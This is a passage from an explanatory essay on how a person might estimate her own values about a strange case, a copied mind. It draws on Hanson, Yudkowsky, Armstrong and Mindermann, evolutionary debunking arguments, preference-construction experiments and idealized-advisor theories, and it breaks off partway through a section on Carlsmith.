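Fitting a simple rule reduces the effect of noise, but it can't remove a bias that affects every rating. If all the woman's ratings were 2 points too high, the flat rule would give 7 instead of 5, and the detailed rule would start at 5.5 instead of 3.5. The misfits and the scores wouldn't change, so the calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

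More ratings wouldn't help either, because bias doesn't average out. Beckstead compares this to a compass whose needle swings around a direction other than north.

Hanson's method of leaving out suspect data helps if she knows where the bias is. If she thinks guilt inflates her ratings of promises to family, she can rely on her other ratings, though she might then miss a real difference between those promises and others. Beckstead would have her rely more on her priors, but those may come from the same upbringing as her intuitions and share their bias. A bias can also be simple and consistent. If she favoured people like herself in every kind of case, she might mistake that prejudice for one of her values when she looked for the simplest pattern.

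She should also be careful about dismissing a judgement that never changes. Under the mind rule, a death at twenty and a death at ninety are equally bad. If she rates the death at twenty as worse every time, noise is a poor explanation. To keep the rule, she would have to identify a bias that could produce the difference.

### Testing a rule without knowing the answer

Powers points out that nobody can check a verdict on a trolley case as easily as a weather forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky. Scientists also test models on data they held back while building them, but Powers questions whether ethicists have enough good data to do this and asks how they would choose what to hold back.

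The woman can partly make up for the shortage with *leave-one-out* testing. She hides one of her eight ratings, fits both rules to the other seven, and predicts the hidden rating with each rule. After doing this for every rating, she adds up each rule's squared misses and gets about 10.4 for the flat rule and 8 for the detailed rule. The detailed rule predicts her ratings somewhat better, and this test doesn't require her to assume a value for σ². With only eight ratings, though, such a small advantage could easily be luck.

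This test can detect a rule that fits noise, but not one that reproduces a bias, because the hidden ratings share the bias. Comparing the rules with what she actually did about promises would be a more independent check. Neither test would show how well a rule works for copies. The theorem behind the scoring formula has a similar limit because it applies only to new readings of the same kind as the old ones.

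### If there is no simple rule to find

Some philosophers, called *particularists*, deny that morality follows general rules. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, someone's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

Beckstead's version of curve fitting is compatible with this view, because he counts any complete account of morality as a theory, even a messy one that depends on circumstances. The method only needs enough regularity that familiar cases make some answers about unfamiliar cases more probable than others. If the woman's values had no regularity at all, she could infer nothing about the copy from her judgements about promises, deaths and forgotten evenings, and would have only her direct reaction to it. A particularist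 could also use a simple rule as a model, in Powers's sense, and expect it to fail in some cases.

A more moderate objection is that the rules exist but are complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, takes this view of human values in *Nonparametric Ethics*, a reply to Hanson. He accepts that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one even when the truth is complicated, because noise affects it less. But he thinks people have enough data about their values to support a rule longer than a few short sentences. He also worries that someone with a single grand principle will use elaborate excuses to make it fit what she really values.

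Yudkowsky's alternative is to average the known cases most like the new one, much as the averaged version of case-based decision theory does. He compares this to equality before the law. People who tailor each decision to the individual are likely to favour their friends, so a society can reduce error by requiring similar decisions in similar cases.

The promise example supports his point about data. Suppose the woman rated eighty promises instead of eight, and each rule missed by as much on average as before. The misfits would be 80 and 20. At σ² = 2, the flat rule won with eight promises, but with eighty it would score 21 and the detailed rule 9. The flat rule would win only if σ² were above 10.

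In a comment on *Nonparametric Ethics*, Hanson replied that a rule can have only about as many parameters as the noisy readings are worth in clear ones, whether that is ten or a thousand. He added that people can more easily communicate a short rule and check whether others are following it. That matters for a shared moral code but not for the woman's private estimate. Yudkowsky said that he would fit a straight line to twenty points that looked mostly straight.

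He also agreed that averaging similar cases works badly far from the data. The woman has no clear readings about copies, so she may have to use a short rule there even if her values are complicated. Since she would be choosing it only because she lacks evidence for a longer one, she should expect it to make larger errors about copies than about promises.

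## Which influences on a person count as error

The woman can correct her judgements only if she has some idea which of them are mistaken. She can look for clues in their history, which Hanson calls their causal origins. She might trace her unease about copies to a film she saw at the age of eight, her grandmother's funeral and an inherited fear of death. She would then understand the unease better, but she would still have to decide which of these causes to embrace as part of herself and which to reject as random error. Hanson calls this the hard question.

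### Hanson's two extremes

At one extreme, she accepts every influence on her choices. If two choices seem to conflict, she adopts any theory that makes them consistent, however contrived. Suppose she agrees to the copy because the sun is shining when the company rings. She admits that she would have refused in the rain, but she has now become someone who values such copies. She then tries to keep her later choices consistent with this one. Hanson also mentions a looser version, in which she accepts each new choice whether or not it fits the old ones.

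This extreme sets the bias b(x) and the noise e to zero in the formula r = v(x) + b(x) + e, so every reading r is correct. In the looser version, she can never be wrong about what she values, but she also has nothing to estimate, because her value in an unfamiliar case is whatever she chooses there. That doesn't help her while she is still choosing.

At the other extreme, she sees herself mainly as a product of natural selection, both of genes and of *memes*, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Her one core value is to keep being selected. Her kindness, her curiosity and her fear of death are only guesses about how to do that, and she drops any guess that stops working. She counts as error anything that won't help her descendants be selected in the long run.

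Most people are somewhere in between. They keep some traits that once helped their ancestors to reproduce, even if those traits no longer do, and reject other influences as accidents. Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for separating the two, so he is tempted by the extremes. He finds it hard to accept every accident, so he leans towards natural selection. He grants that this may feel awkward, and asks readers for other principled options.

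But lacking a principle is a weak reason to choose an extreme. Someone who can't state a rule for when a joke becomes cruel doesn't have to choose between telling every joke and telling none.

The second extreme also requires choices that natural selection doesn't settle. A childless priest who converts a thousand people has spread his ideas but not his genes. To compare him with a farmer who has nine children and no followers, the woman would have to decide how many converts are worth one child. She would also have to decide whether a copy of her mind counts as a descendant. If it does, running a million copies for one day would make her very successful by this standard, but only for that day.

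### Adaptation as a goal and as a means

Hanson had defended a similar view in 2021 in *On Evolved Values*, which considers people whose acts reduce the long-term reproduction of the traits behind them. A man who gives so much to strangers that he can't raise a family may be an example, if generosity runs in families. He does some good now but leaves fewer people inclined to do the same. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. He accepts that people can sensibly get rid of parts of themselves that hinder reproduction, such as genetic diseases, but concludes that "we will mainly value reproduction". The only alternative he sees is to stop evolution or slow it greatly, which would require a strong government over all of civilisation.

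This is mostly a prediction about descendants. Even if it is right, it doesn't show what the woman values now. She might be sorry to learn that her great-grandchildren will care only about having children.

Hanson partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*. He still thinks it makes sense for some part of a person to know that it wants long-term evolutionary impact. But he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to manage how the person appears to others, so the values it embraces serve less to guide decisions than to make a good impression. If he is right, the woman should be careful with her pattern intuitions too. She may approve of a pattern, such as treating strangers' copies and her own alike, because it would sound good to others.

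His more recent work is about whole cultures. In a 2024 talk, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that evolution between cultures does more to keep them adaptive than evolution within them, just as evolution between species matters more than evolution within a species. In the last few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war put less pressure on those that remain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his general claim that a culture's habits will tend to become less suited to its survival unless variety and selection are strong enough relative to the speed of drift and environmental change.

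Hanson now calls himself an "adaptionist" about law, culture and government. He fears that small, fertile and inward-looking groups such as the Amish will replace most of today's world culture, and he wants to make that culture more adaptive to save as much of it as possible.

This is easier to accept than the second extreme, because adapting is now partly a way to protect other things. A woman who loves her city's orchestras and free press might agree that they won't last if the people who care about them leave no successors. She could change some of her habits for that reason without deciding that her love of music was an error.

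### The mouse-like descendants

A commenter under Hanson's 2023 post tested the second extreme with a choice between two futures. In one, a person's only descendants are mouse-like rodents without human intelligence. An alien race likes them, carries them around the galaxy and will keep them from extinction for millions of years. In the other, the descendants are intelligent and also survive for millions of years, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The commenter expected Hanson to prefer the second future, although the rodents win by a wide margin on numbers and spread.

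Hanson could reply that this preference is another guess about how to win, since intelligence has usually helped people's descendants. But intelligence doesn't help in this example, so by his rule anyone who still prefers the intelligent descendants is making an error. He could also distrust an intuition about such a strange case. However, he rejected the first extreme because he found it hard to accept, and many people will find the rodents at least as hard to accept.

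Someone who prefers the intelligent descendants may still care about having descendants, while also caring what they are like. The commenter suggests she might go on to ask whether they are honest or kind.

### Subgoals and final goals

In *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), the blogger Peter McCluskey accepts part of Hanson's view. A *terminal* value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* value is something she wants because it leads to something else. McCluskey thinks most human values are instrumental. In his view, selfishness better explains many of the noble aims people claim, and much of their concern with wealth, prestige, safety and health comes from wanting the power to get other things. He suggests that virtually all the values that set humans apart from other species are instrumental.

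McCluskey adds that evolution didn't produce tidy categories. Sex helped spread genes, but people often want it for its own sake. He says that he tends to treat sex as a means to an end under the influence of transhumanists, who hope to change human nature with technology, and that he would probably see it differently in another culture.

McCluskey moves towards Hanson, but only "a bit". One reason he moves is that people tend to exaggerate how many of their goals are terminal. Another is that Hanson's values are easier to satisfy, because the more specific people are about what must survive into the distant future, the less likely they are to get it. McCluskey therefore tries to be more accepting of brain emulations that preserve his identity imperfectly.

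That second reason applies only to goals that are open to change, and McCluskey uses it only for those. If the woman wants a particular cottage by the sea, learning that flats are easier to find doesn't show that she never wanted the cottage.

McCluskey also objects to treating descent as all or nothing. Hanson has argued that future AIs will literally be humanity's descendants, so fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. McCluskey cares how many of his "genes", in which he includes culture, such successors would carry. He points out that mothers are selective about who fathers their children, and that fathers often care whether a child is theirs. These instincts also evolved, so even someone who wanted to follow evolution would have reason to be choosy about their successors.

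### A cause of a value need not be its content

When McCluskey calls sex instrumental, he could be describing its role in evolution or in someone's plans. A couple who use contraception want sex but not its usual evolutionary result, and they aren't mistaken about how the two are connected.

*Thou Art Godshatter* argues that evolution could, in principle, have produced people born with the concept of genetic fitness and a set of strategies for achieving it. Such a person would stop eating fatty food on learning that it no longer improved her fitness, and she would never have invented condoms or cookies. Real people instead have separate drives, which they have because those drives helped their ancestors reproduce.

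*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes the same point about parents, who probably wouldn't stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes. Natural selection helps explain why parents feel this love, but they love their children, not the genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes a related distinction between two kinds of altruism. *Biological altruism* means increasing another creature's reproductive success, and it needs no motive. *Psychological altruism* means deliberately helping someone because you care about her welfare for her own sake. Biological altruism may explain how psychological altruism evolved, but a nurse who sits with a dying patient acts out of care for the patient without increasing the patient's reproductive success.

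Some people say they pursue what is good and not merely what they desire. Hanson replies, on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, which he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that evolution would then have shaped their concept of the good in ways that led them to reproduce. Callard begins her reply by describing a hill where, over time, the rounder objects roll to the bottom. Their shape explains where they end up, but it would be odd to conclude that their purpose is to be there. Similarly, even if natural selection has affected every value the woman has, it doesn't follow that reproduction is what she really values.

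### Evolutionary debunking

In a different argument, philosophers have used the origins of values to argue that people's moral beliefs are unjustified. Sharon Street gave a well-known version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People who cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't, and would have done so whatever the moral facts were.

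Street argues against moral realism. A realist might say that natural selection had no connection with the moral facts. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led people to them, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Alternatively, a realist might say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral facts. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, parents who felt they should care for their children did so and more of those children survived, so moral facts aren't needed to explain why people feel this way.

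Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), sets out the general form:

1. Evolution explains why a person holds some belief about value.
2. Evolution is not a process that tracks the truth about value.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use evolutionary explanations to dismiss some moral intuitions, such as horror at pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but they keep the principle of doing the most good. Kahane warns that it is hard to apply this argument so selectively, because evolution presumably also explains why people think suffering is bad.

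A realist can also dispute the first premise. Evolution may have given people the ability to make moral judgements without determining which judgements they make. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people seem to use evolved brains to form beliefs about physics that evolution didn't shape directly. They might have come to believe in equal human dignity through similar reasoning.

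### Debunking without moral facts

The woman is estimating her own values, so she doesn't need to assume any independent moral facts. Kahane notes that debunking arguments don't work without that assumption, because there are no independent facts for evolved values to get wrong. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, and her argument against realism doesn't challenge parents' love of their children. Even if evolution made the woman care about her children, that is no reason for her to doubt that she does.

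The origin of a reaction can still be a reason for her to doubt it. The film she saw as a child may have left her with the factual belief that copied minds are in constant pain, though the screenwriter had no way of knowing whether this was true. If her objection to copies rests on that belief, she should trust the objection less once she knows where the belief came from. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, who thinks cigarettes are almost harmless, is in a similar position.

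She may also object to the way something influenced her. Suppose she learns that the company secretly paid for the magazine articles that made her comfortable with copies. Even if everything in them is true and she sincerely likes the idea, she could decide not to count that liking, because she doesn't want a seller to choose her values for her.

If the film left her with a shiver but no false belief, she can conclude much less from where the shiver came from. Her respect for minds also came from somewhere, perhaps her parents' religion. She can check whether the shiver appears in other settings and moods, and whether she would want to keep it, but she would have the same reasons to check if she had no idea where it came from.

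In each case she criticises one attitude by relying on another, such as her wish not to be manipulated. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson and Callard argue about whether she could do anything else. Hanson says that people pick up what is in their heads quickly and carelessly, from films, parents and whatever else is around, so they should be open to revising almost all of it. He suggests consistency as one test. Callard replies that anyone who uses this test must value consistency and isn't questioning that value at the time. If she loves buying dresses but also wants space in her bedroom, she can see that the two conflict, but she can't tell from the conflict which to give up.

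Hanson answers that beliefs are no different, since people question any one belief by relying on others. Callard disagrees because doubting a belief means asking whether it is true, and she finds no comparable standard for values. She may want to stay up late and wish she didn't, but that doesn't make the desire doubtful. She thinks people improve their values instead by coming to care more fully about something they already value, after which other things may matter less.

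Both of them accept that a person can hold some values fixed while she examines others, and that is enough agreement for estimating values. The woman can examine one influence at a time this way, relying on whatever she is surest of, and she will end up keeping some and rejecting others. She then has a position between Hanson's extremes, without having the single principle he asked for. Someone else with the same history might keep different influences.

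### Why behaviour doesn't show which acts are mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't show which of her acts were mistakes, however much evidence there is. If they are right, she can't use such an explanation to avoid relying on her own values. They were asking how an AI system could learn what people want, but their argument applies to any observer.

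They assume the observer already knows the woman's *policy* π, which is everything she would do in every possible situation, including the company's offer. This is far more evidence than anyone could have. The observer's task is to divide π into two parts. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what she values. The *planner* p turns those scores into actions, and includes all her biases and lapses. A pair of p and R fits if p(R) = π.

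For any reward function at all, some planner fits. It could be one that ignores the scores and produces π regardless. Suppose the woman visits her mother on Sundays, keeps her promises and eats cake at midnight. Each of these explanations predicts exactly that:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Her mother's company, her promises and her health | Usually well, but she gives in to cake |
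| Perfectly rational | Doing exactly what she does, cake included | Always the best option |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Not doing any of the things she does | Always the worst option |
| No goal | Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |
| Ordinary, reversed | Avoiding her mother, breaking promises and ruining her health | Usually badly, but she slips up over cake |

The perfectly rational explanation resembles Hanson's first extreme, since it treats nothing she does as a mistake.

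More observation can't separate these explanations, because they make the same predictions. Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that produces a pair fitting the observations has a million characters.

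1. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for π. So π needs barely more than a million characters.
2. A few more characters turn π into the explanation with no goal. The planner is "do what π says" and every score is 0.
3. The perfectly rational explanation is also short. An action scores 1 if π includes it and 0 if not, and the planner picks the highest score.
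4. The perfectly anti-rational explanation makes those scores negative and picks the lowest.

These three odd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the ordinary one, since it is the same program with two minus signs added.

A few extra characters can still matter, because a common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit in its program. If the two minus signs took ten digits, the ordinary explanation would start out about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. But the programming language determines which explanation needs the minus signs. If the language's basic operation were to pick the lowest score, the reversed explanation might be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some contrived languages, such as one that writes the correct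 explanation as a single 0. They prove it for languages that can briefly express operations like "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is much more complicated than the odd ones, partly because it would need so much detail. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to specify the size of every such effect. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of getting from behaviour to values. The conjecture is the weaker part of their argument, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the ordinary explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce it. The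 case for the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Physics also has rival theories that no observation can tell apart. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against the angels would also count against general relativity. Physicists can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions, and nobody needs anything else from them. But the woman needs more from an explanation of her behavior than accurate predictions. A friend who believed the reversed explanation would predict her Sundays perfectly, and would try to help her by keeping her away from her mother.

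Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how badly such help could go. If an assistant knows nothing about which reward function it should serve, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function by which its shortfall is at least half the largest that any policy could produce.

The woman also has feelings that an observer can't see, such as regret over the cake. But to use regret as evidence of a mistake, she has to assume that regret generally indicates a mistake. Someone who thinks she is perfectly rational can accept that she feels regret and deny that it is evidence of a mistake. The theorem gives her no reason to drop her assumption about regret, but it does mean she shouldn't expect to prove it from her behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

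### Where assumptions about error come from

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for the missing assumptions about what a person is likely to value or what counts as choosing reasonably well. The most common is that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. This rules out the reversed explanation but gives the wrong answer for the daily smoker, so Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs and temptation. Researchers have since tried programs that start by assuming random error and then adjust that assumption to fit systematic mistakes. Another approach is to train a program on choices where the person's goals are already known.

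Evolution might also provide an assumption. Some psychologists and computer scientists explain biases as sensible uses of limited brainpower, and such habits might have served people well in the environment where humans evolved. An observer could work out which goals would make a habit sensible there. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". Hanson's second extreme equates them in a similar way, but he presents this as a way for a person to see herself, not as something an observer could discover.

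A different approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though he has the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same act, but an observer who could see that she reasoned only from the cards, or only from Bob's manner, could tell which goal she had.

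Causal origins can help the woman most here. The theorem is about what she does, and the process behind it is further evidence. Suppose she wrote down what she was thinking about when she first recoiled from the copy, and every line is about the evening. That is evidence that she recoiled out of concern for the copy rather than dislike of the company. She still has to assume that the words in her notes mean what they seem to. An observer looking directly at a brain would have a harder problem, because they would have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

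People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, although these differ somewhat between cultures. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes these everyday judgements of error as taking a *stance*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's stance, people treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. In the paper's stance, they ask what someone prefers in order to satisfy those preferences, and the best answer for that purpose need not be the one that predicts behaviour most simply.

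Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about which influences count as error. A commenter under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. Most people would accept that her coffee drinking doesn't show what she really wants. The commenter also points out that somebody who tried heroin would afterwards behave as if she wanted it. An observer might conclude that she had wanted heroin all along and that avoiding it was a mistake. Nearly everyone would instead make the sound normative assumption that the drug changed what she wants, and that she learned nothing from it about what she wanted before.

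The woman needs a similar assumption about her copy. If the copy pleads in the evening to go on living, she could treat the plea as evidence that it discovered something about her values during the day or that the day changed them, since it would say the same words in either case.

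## Whether values in unfamiliar cases are found or made

The commenter who told Hanson that there is "only a choice to be made" denied that the woman has anything to estimate. The commenter argued that unless there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind, there is no truth about how she should extend her values to a strange future. On this view, her choice is like deciding whether to eat a piece of cake. She may notice that she would advise a friend against it, but changing her mind as a result is no more correct than not changing it. She could also admit that she would have different values if she lived in that future, and still judge it by her present ones without contradicting herself.

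But people can be wrong about their own tastes, even when no moral fact is involved. Someone may feel sure they want a slice of cake and then leave most of it because they don't like marzipan. The woman could be wrong about the copy in the same way, provided there is already some fact about her to be wrong about. She might have a value that experience would bring out, she might create one only when someone asks, or her value might be whatever a better-informed version of her would want.

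### Values that are already there

The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have coherent, stable preferences from the start. An unfamiliar task can bias a person's choices, but with enough practice and enough at stake, she comes to choose in line with the preferences she already had.

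Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig build on this idea in *Preference Discovery*. One of them expected to dislike celeriac, a root vegetable, but tried it and found that she liked it. It would be odd to say she created this liking by deciding on it. Their model also allows for people who never find out what they like because they refuse to try things they expect to dislike.

Experiments have given the hypothesis mixed support. Robert Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls testing it with colleagues in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Choices that broke the standard rule of decision theory often persisted even after people had repeated practice with real incentives, sometimes in markets. Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, accepts that the theory of rational behaviour can fail direct tests, but he keeps it because no other theory accomplishes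 as much.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to using psychology only to explain departures from rational choice. He compared this to studying only optical illusions, as if accurate vision needed no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2015), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden similarly argue that many economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell but never explain how that agent thinks.

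Kahneman still believed that people recognise some of their choices as truer to themselves than others. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he described an informal test that asked people whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing theirs, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then switched to buying when they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people trust their answer to the cash question more.

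Kahneman found no such preference in the problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. When people saw that the wording had changed their answer, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. He concluded that the true self has no answer to some questions. Sugden doubts that people think in terms of a true self as much as Kahneman supposed, or that they consistently identify it with their calmer moods.

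The woman may be confident that she would rather decide about the copy after a night's sleep than on the eve of a tax deadline, but unsure whether to call the copy's ending a death. Plott's hypothesis is that people discover their preferences through practice, which doesn't help her much with that question either, because she has to decide before she has had any.

### Choosing and pricing

Experiments on gambling gave psychologists a strong reason to doubt that preferences are always there to discover. Suppose one gamble offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while another offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble, but if they own both, they ask a higher price for the long shot, such as $5 compared with $3.80. Their ranking reverses when they set prices instead of choosing.

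Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this *preference reversal* in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got similar results from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 David Grether and Plott ran a version with real money and tighter controls, hoping to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but the reversals persisted.

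The theory of rational choice assumes *procedure invariance*: equivalent ways of asking for a preference should put the options in the same order. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks of preferences that fail this test, "in what sense do they exist?" A later book by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, presents evidence that people often build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Simon et al. (2008) credit other researchers with the idea that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

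However, a reversal doesn't show that both answers are equally arbitrary. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that most reversals happened because people priced the long shot too high. People seem to focus too much on the size of the prize when naming a price. If so, their choices are better evidence of what they want. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that after several rounds of an auction, people's prices mostly agreed with their choices, as Plott would expect.

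The woman could run into the same problem with her ratings. She might rate the copy's ending as a loss of 7 and a friend's broken leg as a loss of 5, but choose to prevent the broken leg if she could prevent only one. She would then need to decide whether the rating or the choice was the mistake, and for copies she has no series of auctions to help her.

### Arbitrary starting points

People can also be consistent about values that began by accident. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments in which people considered an arbitrary number before saying how much something was worth to them. In one, 55 business students wrote down whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. In most of the other experiments, people named the smallest payment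 for which they would listen to an unpleasant noise. They had already heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing.

| People | Arbitrary number | What they valued | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Last two digits of social security number | A cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| 132 | 10¢ or 50¢ | Hearing noises of 10 to 60 seconds | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| 90 | First three digits of social security number, as a price | Hearing noises of 100 to 600 seconds | $3.55 | $5.76 |
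| 53 | 10¢ or $1 | Hearing a 60-second noise (auction bids) | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| 44 | 10¢ or 90¢ | Hearing the first of three noises | 34¢ | 73¢ |
| 59 | One or three minutes | Longest noise they preferred to a nasty drink | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

The keyboard figures compare the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest, so each average comes from only about 11 people. The other comparisons use larger groups and show the same pattern.

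Within each experiment, people's answers were consistent with one another. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. People also asked for more money to hear longer noises, but their later prices depended on their first one. In the experiment with 90 people, those who priced the 600-second noise first asked for $5.16 to hear it, while those who priced shorter noises first asked for $7.15.

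Nine rounds of practice did little to narrow the gap between the people who had considered 10¢ and those who had considered 50¢. In the auctions, bids became more alike within each group of six to eight people, but the groups didn't move towards a common price. So even a stable market price may reflect an arbitrary influence that the bidders had in common.

Ariely and colleagues think a person often begins with a range of acceptable values. She might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the average wine for $25, she might accept or refuse. If she accepts, she treats that choice as a precedent and prices the rare wine above $25. The experiment with 44 people tested this account by showing everyone three numbers, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢, but those who had started with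 10¢ asked for 45¢ and those who had started with 90¢ asked for 63¢. If people had treated the numbers as information about the noises, the order shouldn't have mattered.

This weakens the consistency test for past actions. A person who remembers her earlier choices and tries to match them could pass the test for years, even if her first choice was almost random.

When people ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the arbitrary number they had started with didn't affect its place. The number also made no clear difference to whether they preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice, though with 44 people the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People may therefore know which of two things is worse without knowing how much money either is worth.

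Later experiments suggest that the original effects were unusually large. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a version of the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis of many such experiments found a moderate average effect. Arbitrary numbers probably influence valuations, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

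In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues questioned whether people always know if a familiar experience is pleasant. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if paid. The first group tended to offer money and the second to demand it. In both groups, the sums were larger for longer readings.

The woman's first judgement of the copy could be a similar accident. If a friend asks whether its ending is worse than an 8 out of 10, she may settle on 7, but if he asks whether it is worse than a 2, she may settle on 3. After either answer, she would probably rate a two-day copy a little higher and a one-hour copy a little lower. She could then fit a neat rule to the results, but its neatness wouldn't be evidence for the 7 or the 3. To see how widely her answers vary, she would have to try different starting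 points before committing to an answer.

### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers would accept all of this and still say the woman has a value to estimate. They think her present reactions matter less than what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly.

Peter Railton proposed a theory of this kind in 1986. Roughly, he argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, with perfect powers of reasoning and imagination, would want for her in her actual circumstances. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't desire them. The informed self is an adviser rather than a model to imitate, since someone who knew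 everything might have quite different needs.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these wishes only as far as they agreed.

These theories explain how a person can be wrong about her values even if there are no moral facts beyond her own attitudes. For example, the woman's informed self would drop any objection to the copy that rested only on a false belief from a film. The theories also suggest that she might have a value in a case she has never considered, because there could be a fact about what she would want after considering it fully.

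David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could know everything the theory requires. To compare the lives a person might lead, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Amish life feels different to a farmer who has never known anything else than to someone who remembers working in a city bank. The advisor could live each life in turn and forget the others, but she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and might then no longer see the farmer's life as he did. L. A. Paul's problem with transformative experiences would then apply to the advisor too.

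Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. A person's character and abilities affect how she sees a life and what she notices about it. To take in every possible life, she might have to become so different that her new opinions would have no special authority for the person she actually is.

### Choosing an improved self

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the theory can even identify the right idealized version of a person. He had been inclined to accept the theory, and still thinks it describes simple mistakes well. For example, he imagines a man who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot with no feelings. If the man knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, and it's easy to see why his informed view should count.

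But some influences change a person's values without correcting a mistake. Suppose an altruistic woman learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. Her improved self might be glad to have read it, or equally glad to have avoided it. The change could count as learning a better way to live or as brainwashing. Checking which self kept her real values can't settle the matter, because the theory defines those values as whatever her improved self wants.

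Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which improvements count:

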